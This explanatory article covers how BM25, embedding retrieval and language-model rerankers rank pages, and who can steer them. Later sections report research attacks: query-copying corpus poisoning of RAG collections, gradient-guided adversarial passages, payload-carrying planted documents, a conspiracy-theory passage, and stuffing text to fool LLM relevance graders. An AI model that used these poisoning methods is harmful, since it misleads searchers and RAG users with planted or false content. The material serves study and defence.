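# Who can steer search results when keyword matching gives way to learned semantic retrieval

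## How keyword, embedding and language-model search rank a page

A search engine compares a query with a collection of documents and returns them in ranked order. A high rank brings money and influence, and page owners have competed for it for as long as web search has existed. For decades, engines relied mainly on lexical retrieval, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Many systems now also use dense retrieval, in which a trained neural network turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the system ranks documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's. Some systems then use a language model to reorder the top candidates. These changes affect who can move a page up or down, and how much an outsider can learn about why a page ranks where it does.

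A toy example from the *Quickstart* guide to Sentence Transformers, an open-source library for running embedding models, illustrates the differences. The query is "Which planet is known as the Red Planet?" and the collection holds three one-sentence documents. The one with the answer is "Mars gets its reddish color from iron minerals in its soil." The other two are "Jupiter is the largest planet in our solar system" and the irrelevant "Photosynthesis lets plants turn sunlight into energy."

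### Keyword ranking: BM25

The standard formula for lexical retrieval is BM25, short for "Best Match 25", which grew out of the Okapi search system at City University in London in the 1980s and 1990s. *Latent Terms* (2026), a paper on the inner workings of embedding models, calls it "surprisingly competitive" with neural methods even now. For a query Q and a document D, the score is

$$\text{BM25}(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

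with

$$\text{IDF}(t)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n(t)+0.5}{n(t)+0.5}\right)$$

The sum runs over the words t of the query, and a word that the document lacks adds nothing. IDF, or inverse document frequency, measures how rare a word is. N is the number of documents in the collection, and n(t) is the number that contain the word. Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25*, a textbook chapter, describes a version in which a word found in more than half the documents gets a negative weight. The version above, which *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) uses in a question-answering tool for students, adds 1 inside the logarithm, which keeps every weight positive.

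The fraction increases with term frequency, f(t,D), the number of times the word occurs in the document, but each repetition adds less than the one before. In a document of average length, with $k_1$ at 1.5, one occurrence gives a fraction of 1, two give 1.43, and ten give 2.17. The fraction stays below 2.5 however often the word occurs. This flattening is called saturation, and $k_1$ sets how quickly it happens. At $k_1=0$ only the presence of a word matters, while a very large value makes the score almost proportional to the raw count.

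The formula accounts for length by dividing |D|, the document's word count, by avgdl, the average for the collection. Long documents contain more words of every kind, so the formula discounts them, and b sets how heavily. With b at 0.75, a single occurrence gives 0.69 in a document twice the average length, compared with 1 in one of average length. Stanford NLP recommends $k_1$ between 1.2 and 2 and b at 0.75 when there is no test data for tuning them.

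Suppose the engine, like many, ignores function words such as "is" and "the" when it matches the query against the three documents, and counts "planet" once. The Jupiter sentence contains "planet". The other two contain none of the query's remaining words, since "reddish" is not "red". Because one document in three contains "planet", the word's weight is ln(1 + 2.5/1.5), or 0.98. The Jupiter sentence has nine words, exactly the average, so the fraction is 1. It therefore scores 0.98, and the other two score zero.

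That answer is wrong, but anyone with the formula can see what produced it and what would change it. If the owner of the Mars page rewrites the opening as "The planet Mars gets its red color", the page's score rises from zero to 1.26, with $k_1$ at 1.5 and $b$ at 0.75. Jupiter's score drops to 0.49, although its page hasn't changed, because "planet" now occurs in two of the three documents and so carries less weight. In a collection of millions, one page barely affects how rare a word is, but authors still control their own page's score just as directly.

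### Dense retrieval: distance between embeddings

Researchers call the failure over "reddish" vocabulary mismatch, and it was the main reason for moving beyond keyword matching. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone asking for the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings when the useful passage uses the word "villain". The paper's system has two neural networks, called encoders, one for the question and one for the passages. Each turns a text into a list of 768 numbers. Later systems often use a single network for both, and may put a short task instruction before the query.

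A list of numbers is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow from the origin to a point. To compare two vectors, the engine multiplies them number by number and adds up the results, which gives the dot product:

$$q\cdot d=\sum_i q_i d_i$$

Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two arrows, so only their directions count. For a query at (0.6, 0.8) and a document at (0.8, 0.6), both arrows have length 1, so the dot product and the cosine are both 0.96. Doubling the document's numbers doubles the dot product to 1.92 but leaves the cosine at 0.96. Karpukhin and colleagues got somewhat better results from the dot product than from the cosine, but many current models use the cosine.

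Developers train the encoders on pairs of a question and a passage that answers it. They adjust the networks until the question's vector lies close to that passage's vector and further from those of other passages. The encoders learn from these pairs which words and meanings should count, without anyone specifying them.

Sentence Transformers runs the Red Planet example through Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba that produces 1,024 numbers per text. Mars comes first with 0.61, Jupiter second with 0.44 and photosynthesis last with 0.19. This order is correct, even though the Mars page shares no words with the query. But Mars's score is the sum of 1,024 small products, one for each unlabeled position, so it can't be broken down into contributions from words the way Jupiter's earlier score of 0.98 could.

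Dense retrieval does not always beat BM25. On Natural Questions, a test set built from real Google queries, Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever found an answer among the first 20 passages for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. On another test set, SQuAD, BM25 did better, with 68.8% to the dense retriever's 63.2%. The people who wrote the SQuAD questions had the passages in front of them and reused their words, which the researchers suggest is one reason BM25 did better there. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early dense retrievers also often did worse than BM25 on kinds of text that were not in their training data. Many operators have therefore kept the keyword index and added embeddings to it.

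### Rerankers: query and page in one reading

In dense retrieval, the encoder processes each page before any query arrives. This makes search fast because the engine can store the vectors in advance, but the network never processes the query and the page together. A reranker takes the query and a candidate document as one input, so every word in the query can affect how the network processes every word in the document, and vice versa.

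*Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a reranker built on a language model. The prompt contains an instruction, the query and one document, and frames relevance as a yes-or-no question. The document's score is based on the probability the model gives to "yes" as the next word compared with "no". For the Red Planet query, the engine would run the model three times, once for each sentence, and sort the sentences by score. Other rerankers put several candidates into one prompt and have the model output a ranking.

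In a second example from the same software library, Sentence Transformers' *Usage* guide for rerankers, a small model scores ten passages against the question "How many people live in Berlin?" A sentence about Berlin's museums gets −4.32 and one about the population of Paris gets −4.24, so matching the city or the topic alone did not produce a high score. The top score, 8.92, goes to a passage that puts the wider urban area at about 4.1 million people. The passage with the city's registered population comes second at 8.61. An estimate of how many Muslims live in Berlin comes third at 8.24, although it does not give the city's total population. A reader can guess at the reasons for this order but can't find them in the scores.

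Reading a query and a passage together takes a lot of computation. Karpukhin and colleagues searched 21 million Wikipedia passages, and to rank them all, a reranker would have to run 21 million times for every question. Search engines therefore use rerankers only on a short list.

### How real systems chain the stages

Sentence Transformers' *Retrieve & Re-Rank* guide describes a common arrangement in which a fast lexical or dense search fetches about 100 candidates and a reranker then scores each one against the query. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) tests rerankers that handle images as well as text in the same way, on a top 100. Large web engines such as Google's use many more stages, some hand-built and some learned.

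The reranker only reorders the candidates that the early stage selects. If BM25 alone picks them, the Mars sentence scores zero and never reaches the reranker, however well the reranker would have placed it. Anyone trying to promote a page therefore has to get it into the candidate set first, while keeping it out is enough to bury it.

Hybrid retrieval combines a lexical ranking and a dense ranking into one. Karpukhin and colleagues added the two scores, with a weight on the dense one. A popular alternative, reciprocal rank fusion, uses positions instead of scores. A document in position r of a list gets 1/(60 + r), and the engine adds up the document's values from both lists. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fuses two lists of 100 this way, keeps 50 candidates and cuts those to a final ten.

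Fusion can give odd results because being found by both methods can count for more than being the best match under one. In the toy collection, Jupiter is first on the keyword list and second on the dense list, for a total of 0.033. Mars is first on the dense list but missing from the keyword list, and gets 0.016, so the hybrid ranking puts Jupiter on top. A page author therefore gains by working a few of the query's words into the text.

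In many systems, a language model reads the documents that a search step fetches and writes an answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and most AI search products work this way. The person asking may see only the answer and a few citations, so a document that isn't among the few passed to the model is effectively invisible to them.

### Measuring a ranking, and measuring an attack

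Researchers usually grade a ranking with nDCG@10, the normalized discounted cumulative gain of the first ten results. Human judges first decide how relevant each document is to the query. Each result then earns its relevance grade divided by a discount that grows with its position:

$$\text{nDCG@10}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Z is the same sum for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. If Mars is the only relevant document, dense retrieval scores 1. The hybrid ranking, with Mars in second place, scores 0.63, and a BM25 engine that returns only matching pages scores 0.

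Attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a study's stated goal, which varies between studies. Sung and colleagues count an attempt as successful when at least one document planted for a query reaches the query's top ten, a measure they call target exposure. Other studies use the top 20, or require the language model to repeat a false claim in its answer. A 90% rate in one paper may therefore reflect an easier goal than a 50% rate in another. A high success rate also does not imply that the ranking as a whole is much worse, because a planted page in tenth place counts as a full success under target exposure but can leave nDCG@10 almost unchanged.

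### Five parties who might steer the results

Page authors are the largest group of people who can steer search results. They control the words on their own pages, and with BM25 that is enough to predict what an edit will do. With a language-model reranker, their text becomes part of the model's prompt, which gives them a way to influence the ranking that no keyword formula offered.

Attackers with machine-learning skill also write documents, but they use software to search for text that a particular model will score highly. Planting such documents in a searchable collection is a form of corpus poisoning. Sung and colleagues describe the usual limits on the attacker, who can publish material that the engine indexes but cannot alter the query, the other documents or the retriever. Results also depend on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights,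 the numbers that training produced, and can calculate which change to a draft would raise the draft's score. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, or nothing. Li and colleagues test both conditions. Their black-box attacker has to write text against one model and hope that it also works on another.

Sites that search engines favour have a less visible influence over results. Engines consider more than a page's text, and many rank certain sources higher whatever the query, such as a large forum or an established newspaper. Such a site can get its own pages ranked higher, and may extend that advantage to anyone it allows to post or buy space.

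The model's supplier also influences ranking by choosing what the encoder learns from. Zhang and colleagues used a larger language model to write about 150 million training pairs for Qwen3 Embedding, then kept about 12 million of the better ones for a second round of training. Much smaller sets can also matter. Karpukhin and colleagues started from a general-purpose language model and needed only 1,000 question-and-passage pairs to beat BM25 on Natural Questions. A supplier who slants the pairs, or an intruder who tampers with them, can affect every engine that installs the model. Such tampering is called training-data poisoning, and it changes the ranking rule itself, whereas corpus poisoning changes only the collection being searched.

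The search operator controls the most parts of the ranking process. Operators choose the stages, the size of the short list, the values of $k_1$ and b, and which sites to exclude. With a reranker like Alibaba's, they can also change what counts as relevant by rewriting a plain-English instruction in the prompt. One company may fill several of these roles, as Google does by running a search engine and building embedding models.

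### Three levels of legibility

Legibility is how well someone outside a search system can understand its ranking, and it can be split into three levels. At the most demanding level, an outsider can read the ranking rule, such as the BM25 formula, and explain why one page ranks above another. At the next, an outsider can reproduce the score a page receives for a query. At the least demanding, an outsider can test the system's behaviour by sending queries, changing one thing at a time and observing how the ranking changes.

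Reaching one of these levels does not guarantee the ones below it. If a company runs BM25 with its own settings and publishes nothing, its engineers can read the rule and explain any result in a few lines of arithmetic, but outsiders can do neither. Alibaba lets anyone download Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B under a permissive licence, so a student with a laptop can reproduce the 0.61 for Mars. But neither the student nor Alibaba can simply read off why the score is 0.61 and not 0.5.

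| Search system | Can an outsider read the rule? | Recompute a score? | Test behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with public settings and a public collection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BM25 with public settings and a private collection | Yes | No, the word counts are missing | Yes, by querying it |
| BM25 with secret settings | No, though its engineers can | No | Yes, by querying it |
| Downloadable embedding model, public collection | No, and neither can its makers | Yes | Yes |
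| AI search service with an undisclosed model | No | No | Yes, by querying it |

A BM25 score depends on how many documents in the collection contain each word, so knowing the public formula is not enough to recompute it if the collection is private. Sung and colleagues therefore treat an attacker who knows which query words are rarest in the collection as unusually well informed.

The "no" entries result from secrecy, where someone withholds a rule they can read, and from opacity, where even those who hold the rule cannot read it. A court or regulator can end secrecy by ordering disclosure. If the owner of an embedding model received the same order, they would hand over a file of hundreds of millions of numbers, which would not explain why Mars ranked above Jupiter. A live AI search service often has both problems, since its owner withholds a model that even the owner cannot read.

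Recomputed similarity scores can also mislead, because a score is meaningful only in comparison with others from the same model. Google warns in *Generating Embeddings with EmbeddingGemma 2 and Sentence Transformers* that two completely unrelated sentences can score about 0.69 with EmbeddingGemma 2. With Alibaba's small model, the right answer scored 0.61.

Learned models also vary in how opaque they are. SPLADE models, which Sentence Transformers includes, output one weight for each entry in a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces, and nearly all the weights are zero. One can see which words a page scored on, but not why the network produced those weights. *Latent Terms* claims in its full title that ordinary dense retrievers contain "trivially extractable" vocabularies to which BM25 can be applied. If that holds widely, some of their apparent opacity comes from a lack of tools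 for inspecting them.

Being able to recompute a page's score is often enough to steer its ranking. The owner of the Mars page could download the embedding model, try fifty phrasings of the same sentence and publish the one that scores highest against the query, without knowing why it does. An auditor could use the same model to check whether it favours one brand over another. Both would be assuming that the live search engine runs that model unchanged, which its operator may never have confirmed.

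## Copying the query: a test on keyword, embedding and combined search

Keyword stuffing, the oldest way to game a text search engine, means repeating the words people search for until the page ranks. BM25 limits the benefit through saturation. With $k_1$ at 1.2 and a page of average length, one occurrence of a word gives a factor of 1.0, two give 1.38 and ten give 1.96, so the nine extra occurrences together add slightly less than the first. The factor never exceeds 2.2, however often the word is repeated.

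Adding a query word that the page lacks raises its score much more than repeating one it already has. Suppose a query has four equally rare words. A page that uses one of them ten times scores 1.96 times the weight of a single word, while a page that uses each of them once scores 4 times that weight. The easiest way to raise a page's BM25 score substantially is therefore to copy the whole query into it. The length correction makes the gain even larger on a very short page. With b at 0.75, a single occurrence counts 1.58 instead of 1.0 on a page one tenth of the average length, so a page that contains only the query scores very well.

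Comparing meanings does not protect dense retrieval against pages that copy the query, because the text closest in meaning to a query is the query itself. If an engine encodes queries and pages with the same model and adds no instruction to either, an exact copy of the query gets a cosine of 1, the maximum.

### Planted copies in four search systems

Sung and colleagues tested how well copying the query works under different kinds of search. They used 623 queries from two public test collections. SciFact has 300 scientific claims and 5,183 documents, and NFCorpus has 323 health queries and 3,633 documents. For each query, they planted up to five documents containing its full text. In the main test, each planted document also contained a "payload", a stock passage from a benchmark of attacks on language models.

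The test compared four systems: BM25, latent semantic analysis (LSA), a hybrid that merged the BM25 and LSA rankings based on each document's position in them, and BGE-small, a modern embedding model with 33 million parameters. LSA is an early statistical method that represents a text's meaning using patterns in which words tend to occur together, here with 64 numbers per text. The table gives the results with five planted documents per query. Exposure is the share of queries for which at least one planted document reached the top ten.

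| System | SciFact nDCG@10, clean → attacked | SciFact exposure | NFCorpus nDCG@10, clean → attacked | NFCorpus exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.662 → 0.255 | 100% | 0.308 → 0.181 | 87.6% |
| LSA | 0.295 → 0.119 | 100% | 0.221 → 0.131 | 82.4% |
| Hybrid (BM25 and LSA) | 0.465 → 0.183 | 100% | 0.267 → 0.160 | 91.0% |
| BGE-small | 0.713 → 0.271 | 100% | 0.345 → 0.205 | 98.8% |

BGE-small was the best search system on both collections before the attack, but it was no more resistant than BM25. On SciFact, it lost 62% of its nDCG@10, almost exactly as much as BM25 did. On NFCorpus, a planted document reached the top ten more often with BGE-small than with BM25.

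The planted documents mostly pushed relevant results down the top ten rather than out of it. When five copies take the first five places, a relevant document that was first drops to sixth, and its contribution to nDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0.36. The SciFact losses are close to that size. Under BM25, 74% of SciFact queries still had a relevant document in the top ten, down from 80% before the attack. A person scrolling through ten links might still find the relevant document, but a RAG system that gives its language model only the first five documents might pass on nothing but planted text.

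Combining BM25 with LSA also didn't help. On NFCorpus, the hybrid had higher exposure than either method alone. A copy of the query can rank first in both lists, which gives it twice the fused score of a page that ranks first in only one. Sung and colleagues did not test the more common pairing of BM25 with a modern embedding model.

The systems did differ in how they treated the rest of the planted text. Under BM25, adding the payload to the copied query changed nDCG@10 by at most 0.004. Words outside the query can lower a BM25 score only by making the page longer. In LSA and in embedding models, every word can shift the position of the whole text, so a payload may move the page away from the query. With BGE-small on NFCorpus, documents containing only the query cut nDCG@10 to 0.137, while those that also carried a payload cut it to 0.205. Under embedding search, then, an attack that carries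 a message is slightly weaker than one that only takes up places in the results, though on SciFact the difference was close to zero.

Under the hybrid, a single planted document was enough for 100% exposure on SciFact and 88.9% on NFCorpus. The other four copies mainly pushed the good results further down. When the researchers planted five documents for every query at once, so that planted text made up 22% of the SciFact collection and 31% of NFCorpus, documents aimed at one query began to turn up for others. On NFCorpus under LSA, an average of seven of the top ten results were planted. The matches with other queries were accidental, whereas building passages to match many queries at once is a separate and more technical attack.

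These collections are small and have no spam filter, no links and no record of which sites are trustworthy, so the exposure figures are weak evidence of how often copying the query would work on the open web. The figures apply better to a company's document store or a small RAG application, if outsiders can add text to it.

### When the attacker knows only part of the query

An attacker rarely knows the exact wording of a future query. Sung and colleagues therefore planted documents that contained a payload and only two or four of the query's words, chosen at random. They ran this test only on the hybrid search.

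| Queries | Average number of usable query words | Exposure with two words | Exposure with four words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, all 300 | 8.3 | 50.7% | 94.0% |
| SciFact, the 162 longest | 10.6 | 39.5% | 89.5% |
| NFCorpus, all 323 | 2.5 | 84.8% | 90.1% |

The alarming NFCorpus results come from queries with so few usable words that two are often the whole query, so the long SciFact queries are a better test of partial knowledge. On SciFact, two words, a fifth of the query, got a planted document into the top ten two times in five. Four words, about 40% of the query, worked almost as well as the full text, and it isn't hard to guess four words that someone will use to ask about a known topic.

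The obvious defence is to reject documents that match the query suspiciously well. Sung and colleagues tried a filter that measures how much of the query a document contains, giving rare words more weight, and drops any document above a threshold. With the threshold at 95% coverage, the filter removed every full copy from both collections. On clean data, it lowered the hybrid's nDCG@10 only slightly on SciFact, from 0.465 to 0.440, but roughly halved it on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134. Good answers to a two-word query usually contain both words, so the filter removed those too.

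The 95% filter also did little against an attacker with four words on SciFact, where exposure was still 78.0%. Lowering the threshold to 40% cut exposure to 5.3%, but clean nDCG@10 fell to 0.082, too low for a useful search engine. Sung and colleagues also tried a common diversity method that demotes results resembling those already chosen. It left exposure unchanged because no result above the first planted copy resembled it.

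### Contests between authors

An attacker may plant text only once, but page owners and their rivals watch their rankings and keep editing. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, using what they describe as the first dataset of its kind. Students in a course wrote short documents for given queries, saw how a hidden ranking function ordered them, and revised them for the next round. Students whose documents lost gradually made them more like the previous winners.

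The paper also shows why imitation is a reasonable strategy for someone who can't see the ranking rule. As an illustration, each page an author might write can be treated as a point on a line from 0 to 1, with a score that is assumed to rise to a single peak and then fall. If an author at 0.3 loses to one at 0.6, the peak can't lie below 0.3, because then the page at 0.3 would have won. Moving away from the winner therefore can't help, but moving toward it might. Editing also takes some effort, so the author takes the shortest step to a page that could still be the best. Raifer and colleagues prove that this strategy minimises regret, the gap between the author's result and what the author could have achieved by knowing the rule. Most effective rankers don't have a single peak, as the paper says, but authors who see only the results may act as though they do.

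So authors can gradually work out what a secret or unreadable rule rewards as long as they can see who won, though such a rule may still make some wins harder. In *Competitive Retrieval*, Nachimovsky and Raiber (2024) ran ten-round contests with 84 students, who tried to rank for three wordings of the same question at once. One ranker combined nine measurements of a page, including its BM25 score, its length and its share of function words. The other was BERT, an older neural language model trained to rank passages. Of the pages that won any wording, at least 65% won all three under the first ranker, compared with fewer than 9% under BERT.

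Oddly for a model that is supposed to look past wording, BERT's rankings changed far more when the question was rephrased, so an author had to compete for a high ranking on each phrasing separately. This makes it harder for one page to dominate a topic, but users who ask the same thing in different words see different top results.

Student contests are slow and hard to scale, so *CSP* (2025), a simulator for ranking contests, uses language models instead of students as authors. Software authors also make it possible to test directly whether the type of ranker changes who wins. In *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*, Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025) had several editing programs revise pages from earlier student contests. The word-matching editor swapped in a sentence with more query words, or one closer to the wording of top-ranked pages. The embedding editor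 chose its sentence by comparing vectors, and the other editors were language models prompted to improve the page's rank. The table shows the average number of places a page gained, as a share of the most it could have gained.

| Who edited the page | Ranked by BM25 | Ranked by Contriever (embedding model) | Ranked by Gemma (language model) | Ranked by Llama (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
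| Students | 0.071 | 0.179 | 0.117 | 0.078 |
| Word-matching editor | 0.430 | 0.253 | 0.158 | 0.049 |
| Contriever editor | 0.269 | 0.363 | 0.226 | 0.094 |
| Gemma editor | 0.217 | 0.273 | 0.497 | 0.280 |
| Llama editor | 0.084 | 0.268 | 0.354 | 0.640 |

The type of ranker clearly affects which editor wins. Every editor did best under the ranker that shared its method, and the Llama editor went from the weakest program under BM25 to the strongest under Llama. Nachimovsky and colleagues tuned each editor's settings separately for each ranker, so the figures are somewhat inflated, but the tuning can't explain a pattern this strong. Anyone who knows or guesses which model an engine runs therefore has an advantage, and a company that supplies both the ranking model and a popular writing assistant has a larger one.

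Other contests suggest that an author doesn't need this knowledge. Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025), in *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models*, wrote 192 prompts that asked GPT-4o to improve a page's rank, most of them with examples of past rankings. They tested the prompts under a ranker built from hand-made measurements and under E5, an embedding model. The same two prompts were among the best three under both rankers. Both prompts included the recent rankings of rival pages for the same query, information any page owner can collect.

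In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Mistral, on contest results to prefer revisions that ranked first over those that ranked last. The training used no scores or information about the ranker's internals. In contests of 30 rounds against four untrained models, where chance would give it 20% of the wins, the model won 60% under the ranker it was trained on. A version trained against Contriever won 58% under BM25, which was not used in its training. But a version trained against E5 won only 29% under BM25 and 28% under Contriever, and the last figure was not clearly better than its best rival's 25%. Training against one ranker can therefore help an author under another, but not reliably.

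As pages are rewritten to rank higher, resembling a winning page may become a weaker sign of quality. In *CHASE*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 rounds of rewriting against a fixed language-model ranker in six areas, including retail, news and general web questions. In each round, they identified the five measurable features that best distinguished the winners, and a second language model rewrote some of the losing pages to match. A third model graded the pages for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. At the start, pages closer to the winning profile tended to be slightly better, but after 20 rounds this link had weakened in all six areas. For web questions, the correlation fell from 0.20 to 0.10. When the rewriting targeted randomly chosen features instead, the link weakened much less or not at all in the three areas where they tried it.

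The effect is modest, because the pages did not generally get worse and the correlations were weak to begin with. It is still a reason to doubt that competition alone will make rank a better guide to quality.

### Did semantic search end keyword stuffing?

The contests only partly support a common view that Mordo and colleagues repeat in their introduction. On this view, authors have moved from keyword stuffing to writing that fits what the searcher wants, because dense retrieval puts meaning ahead of exact words. In the table above, the word-matching editor gained 0.253 under an embedding ranker, less than under BM25 but more than the students did. In Nachimovsky and Raiber's contests, 9% of the pages written without AI tools were keyword-stuffed according to most judges, and this share did not differ between the two rankers. The students didn't know which ranker they faced, so this result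 shows what authors try, not what works.

In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) pasted a query one, two or three times at the start of passages unrelated to it, then added each passage to a collection of more than eight million. With one copy of the query, the passage reached the top five in 0% to 18% of cases, depending on which of five embedding models did the ranking. Two copies raised that to between 20% and 35%, and three to between 34% and 47%. Four small rerankers did worse, placing the passage in the top five in 43% to 61% of cases with three copies.

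These rates are lower than Sung and colleagues' because the task was harder. Tamber and Lin planted one passage instead of five, filled it mostly with unrelated text, and ranked it against over a thousand times as many other passages. Repetition also works differently here than under BM25, where the first copy raises the score most. An embedding model represents the whole passage with one vector, and a single copied question in a paragraph about something else barely changes that vector. Each further copy makes the query a larger share of the text. Tamber and Lin did not run BM25 on the same passages, so their results don't show which kind of search is easier to manipulate by repeating the query.

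Copying the complete question worked better than the classic method of stuffing, which is to list only the query's keywords. Three copies of the keyword list put a passage in the top five in 13% to 32% of cases. BM25 would treat the list and the question almost alike, because the words missing from the list are function words that carry little or no weight. BM25 also ignores position, but for most of the embedding models a copy at the start of the passage did better than one in the middle or at the end. Strings of random words with the query pasted in usually ranked higher than real passages treated the same way, perhaps because they had no subject of their own to compete with the query.

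Attackers have adapted to this. *InceptionRAG* (2026), a method for poisoning RAG systems, puts the query at the top of a document as a subject line and its keywords at the bottom as tags, where they look like ordinary formatting. It does this because, according to the paper, dense retrievers such as Contriever are "highly sensitive to lexical overlap".

Operators can look for pasted queries directly. Tamber and Lin trained a classifier on doctored passages, and across seven test sets it missed at most 2.2% of the passages with a pasted query. It wrongly flagged between 0.3% and 3.2% of undoctored passages, which would be a lot of pages in a web-sized index. A second classifier, which differed only in some of its other training examples, missed up to 11.6% of the pasted queries, so detection is less dependable than the first result suggests.

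The claim holds up best for large language models. Tamber and Lin asked a 2024 version of GPT-4o to grade passages for relevance from 0 to 3, and it almost never gave a stuffed passage a 2 or a 3, however many copies the passage contained. Llama-3.1, a much smaller model, did nearly as well, except that it gave 22% of random-word passages at least a 2 when the query's keywords came at the end. This fits the contest table, where the word-matching editor gained almost nothing under the Llama ranker.

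GPT-4o also gave high grades when Tamber and Lin put an unrelated sentence at the start of a passage that answered the query. It gave 98% of these passages at least a 2, and 53% a perfect 3. These grades aren't clearly wrong, because the passages still contain the answer. But an author can get an advertisement or a false claim past such a model by putting it in front of a good answer.

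## One passage for many queries: corpus poisoning of embedding search

Copying a query into a page helps only someone who knows roughly what people will type. An attacker spreading a false claim about a vaccine, for example, wants to rank for hundreds of questions without knowing their wording in advance. BM25 makes this hard because a page scores only on the query words it contains, and a short page has room for few of them. Embedding search instead represents each passage and each query as a single point and compares the points, so one passage can be close to a group of queries while containing almost none of their words.

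### Aiming at the average query

The attacker starts with a sample of queries, Q, and looks for the passage a with the highest average similarity to them. If E stands for the embedding model, the objective is

$$\arg\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E(q)\cdot E(a)\;=\;\arg\max_{a}\ \bar q\cdot E(a),\qquad \bar q=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E(q)$$

The two forms are equal because averaging the dot products gives the same number as one dot product with the average query, $\bar q$. The attacker therefore has a single target, $\bar q$, however large the sample is.

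If three queries have embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), their average is (0.8, 0.47), which becomes (0.86, 0.50) when scaled to length 1. A passage planted with that embedding has cosine similarities of 0.86, 0.99 and 0.92 with the three queries. If the best genuine page for each query reaches only 0.85, the planted passage ranks first for all three, although it answers none of them.

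This works only when the queries lie close together. For queries at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the average points along (0, 1), and a passage there has cosines of 0, 1 and 0, so it matches only the second query. Attackers therefore group the sampled queries by similar embeddings and write one passage for each group.

Finding a text whose embedding is close to the target is harder than calculating the target, because words can't be adjusted by small amounts the way numbers can. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) solved this with a guided search over words. The search starts from a real passage and picks one of its 50 tokens (words or word pieces) at random. It uses the model's gradient, which measures how the similarity responds to small changes in the input, to estimate which replacement tokens would help most. It then computes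 the actual similarity for the 100 most promising replacements and keeps the best. This process repeats 5,000 times. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so the attack needs white-box access.

The resulting text is mostly gibberish. The passage for one group of basketball queries contains "rookie", "bulls" and "baskets" among strings such as "oblast exceed continuity improvement". It shares only the word "how" with one of the queries in that group, "how many points did lebron have in the finals".

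### The first results, and one very weak model

Zhong and colleagues wrote such passages using the training queries of the Natural Questions collection, planted them among its 2.7 million passages, and tested them on 3,452 other queries. The table shows the share of test queries for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20.

| Embedding model | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
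|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR-mul | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR-nq | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

DPR-nq is the retriever that Karpukhin and colleagues trained on Natural Questions, and DPR-mul is a version trained on several question sets. Contriever learned from text without labelled questions and answers. Contriever-ms is the same model after further training on MS MARCO, a large set of real web queries and passages.

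The 98.1% success rate with ten passages comes from one unusually weak model. On DPR-nq, ten passages reached the top 20 for under 4% of queries. Adding passages made the attack more successful on every model. With 500 passages, under 0.02% of the collection, it succeeded on at least half the test queries for every model. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) notes that these results assume an attacker who has the complete set of training queries. Natural Questions has about 133,000 of them.

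The passages also worked on subjects they were not written for. Zhong and colleagues took the 50 passages they had made for Contriever using Natural Questions and planted them in other collections. At least one appeared in the top 20 results for 94.1% of finance questions, 97.2% of questions from the forum site Quora and 90.0% of queries about COVID-19. The lowest rate was 69.6%, on a collection of debate arguments.

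To test whether the attack worked simply because the test queries resembled the training ones, the researchers planted, for each test query, only the passage written for the group it fitted best. On a collection of scientific papers, success fell from 76.1% to 28.6%, so most of the successes there had come from passages aimed at other groups of queries. This suggests that the passages attract queries in general. The researchers ran the transfer tests only on Contriever, so the near-perfect rates are weak evidence about other models.

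Gibberish in the results doesn't persuade anyone, so in another test on Contriever, the researchers started each passage with a conspiracy theory about chemtrails and let the program choose only the words after it. The success rate fell to 11.7% with one passage and 59.6% with ten. The researchers conclude that users would see the message after two or three queries. That assumes people look through 20 results, but a RAG system that passes 20 passages to its language model would include the message that often.

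### What the BM25 control shows

Zhong and colleagues also attacked BM25 and failed, though this does not prove that keyword search is safe. They divided the training queries into 50 groups and searched for the passage with the highest average BM25 score in each group. This produced passages that repeated a single token, such as "what" 50 times. Planting all 50 passages did not mislead the search on any test query. The passages written for Contriever also failed on every test query when BM25 ranked the results.

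A word such as "what" raises a passage's average score because it occurs in so many questions, but it carries little weight in any of them. Genuine passages contain the rarer words that distinguish one question from another, so they easily outscore a passage built from such common words.

The control repeated one word 50 times, which was probably not the strongest attack available and may have been a weak one. Because of saturation, the fiftieth copy adds only about 0.001 to the word's fraction in the BM25 formula (with $k_1$ at 1.2), while a new word from the group's queries would add 1.0. A passage of 50 different words from those queries should therefore have had a higher average score.

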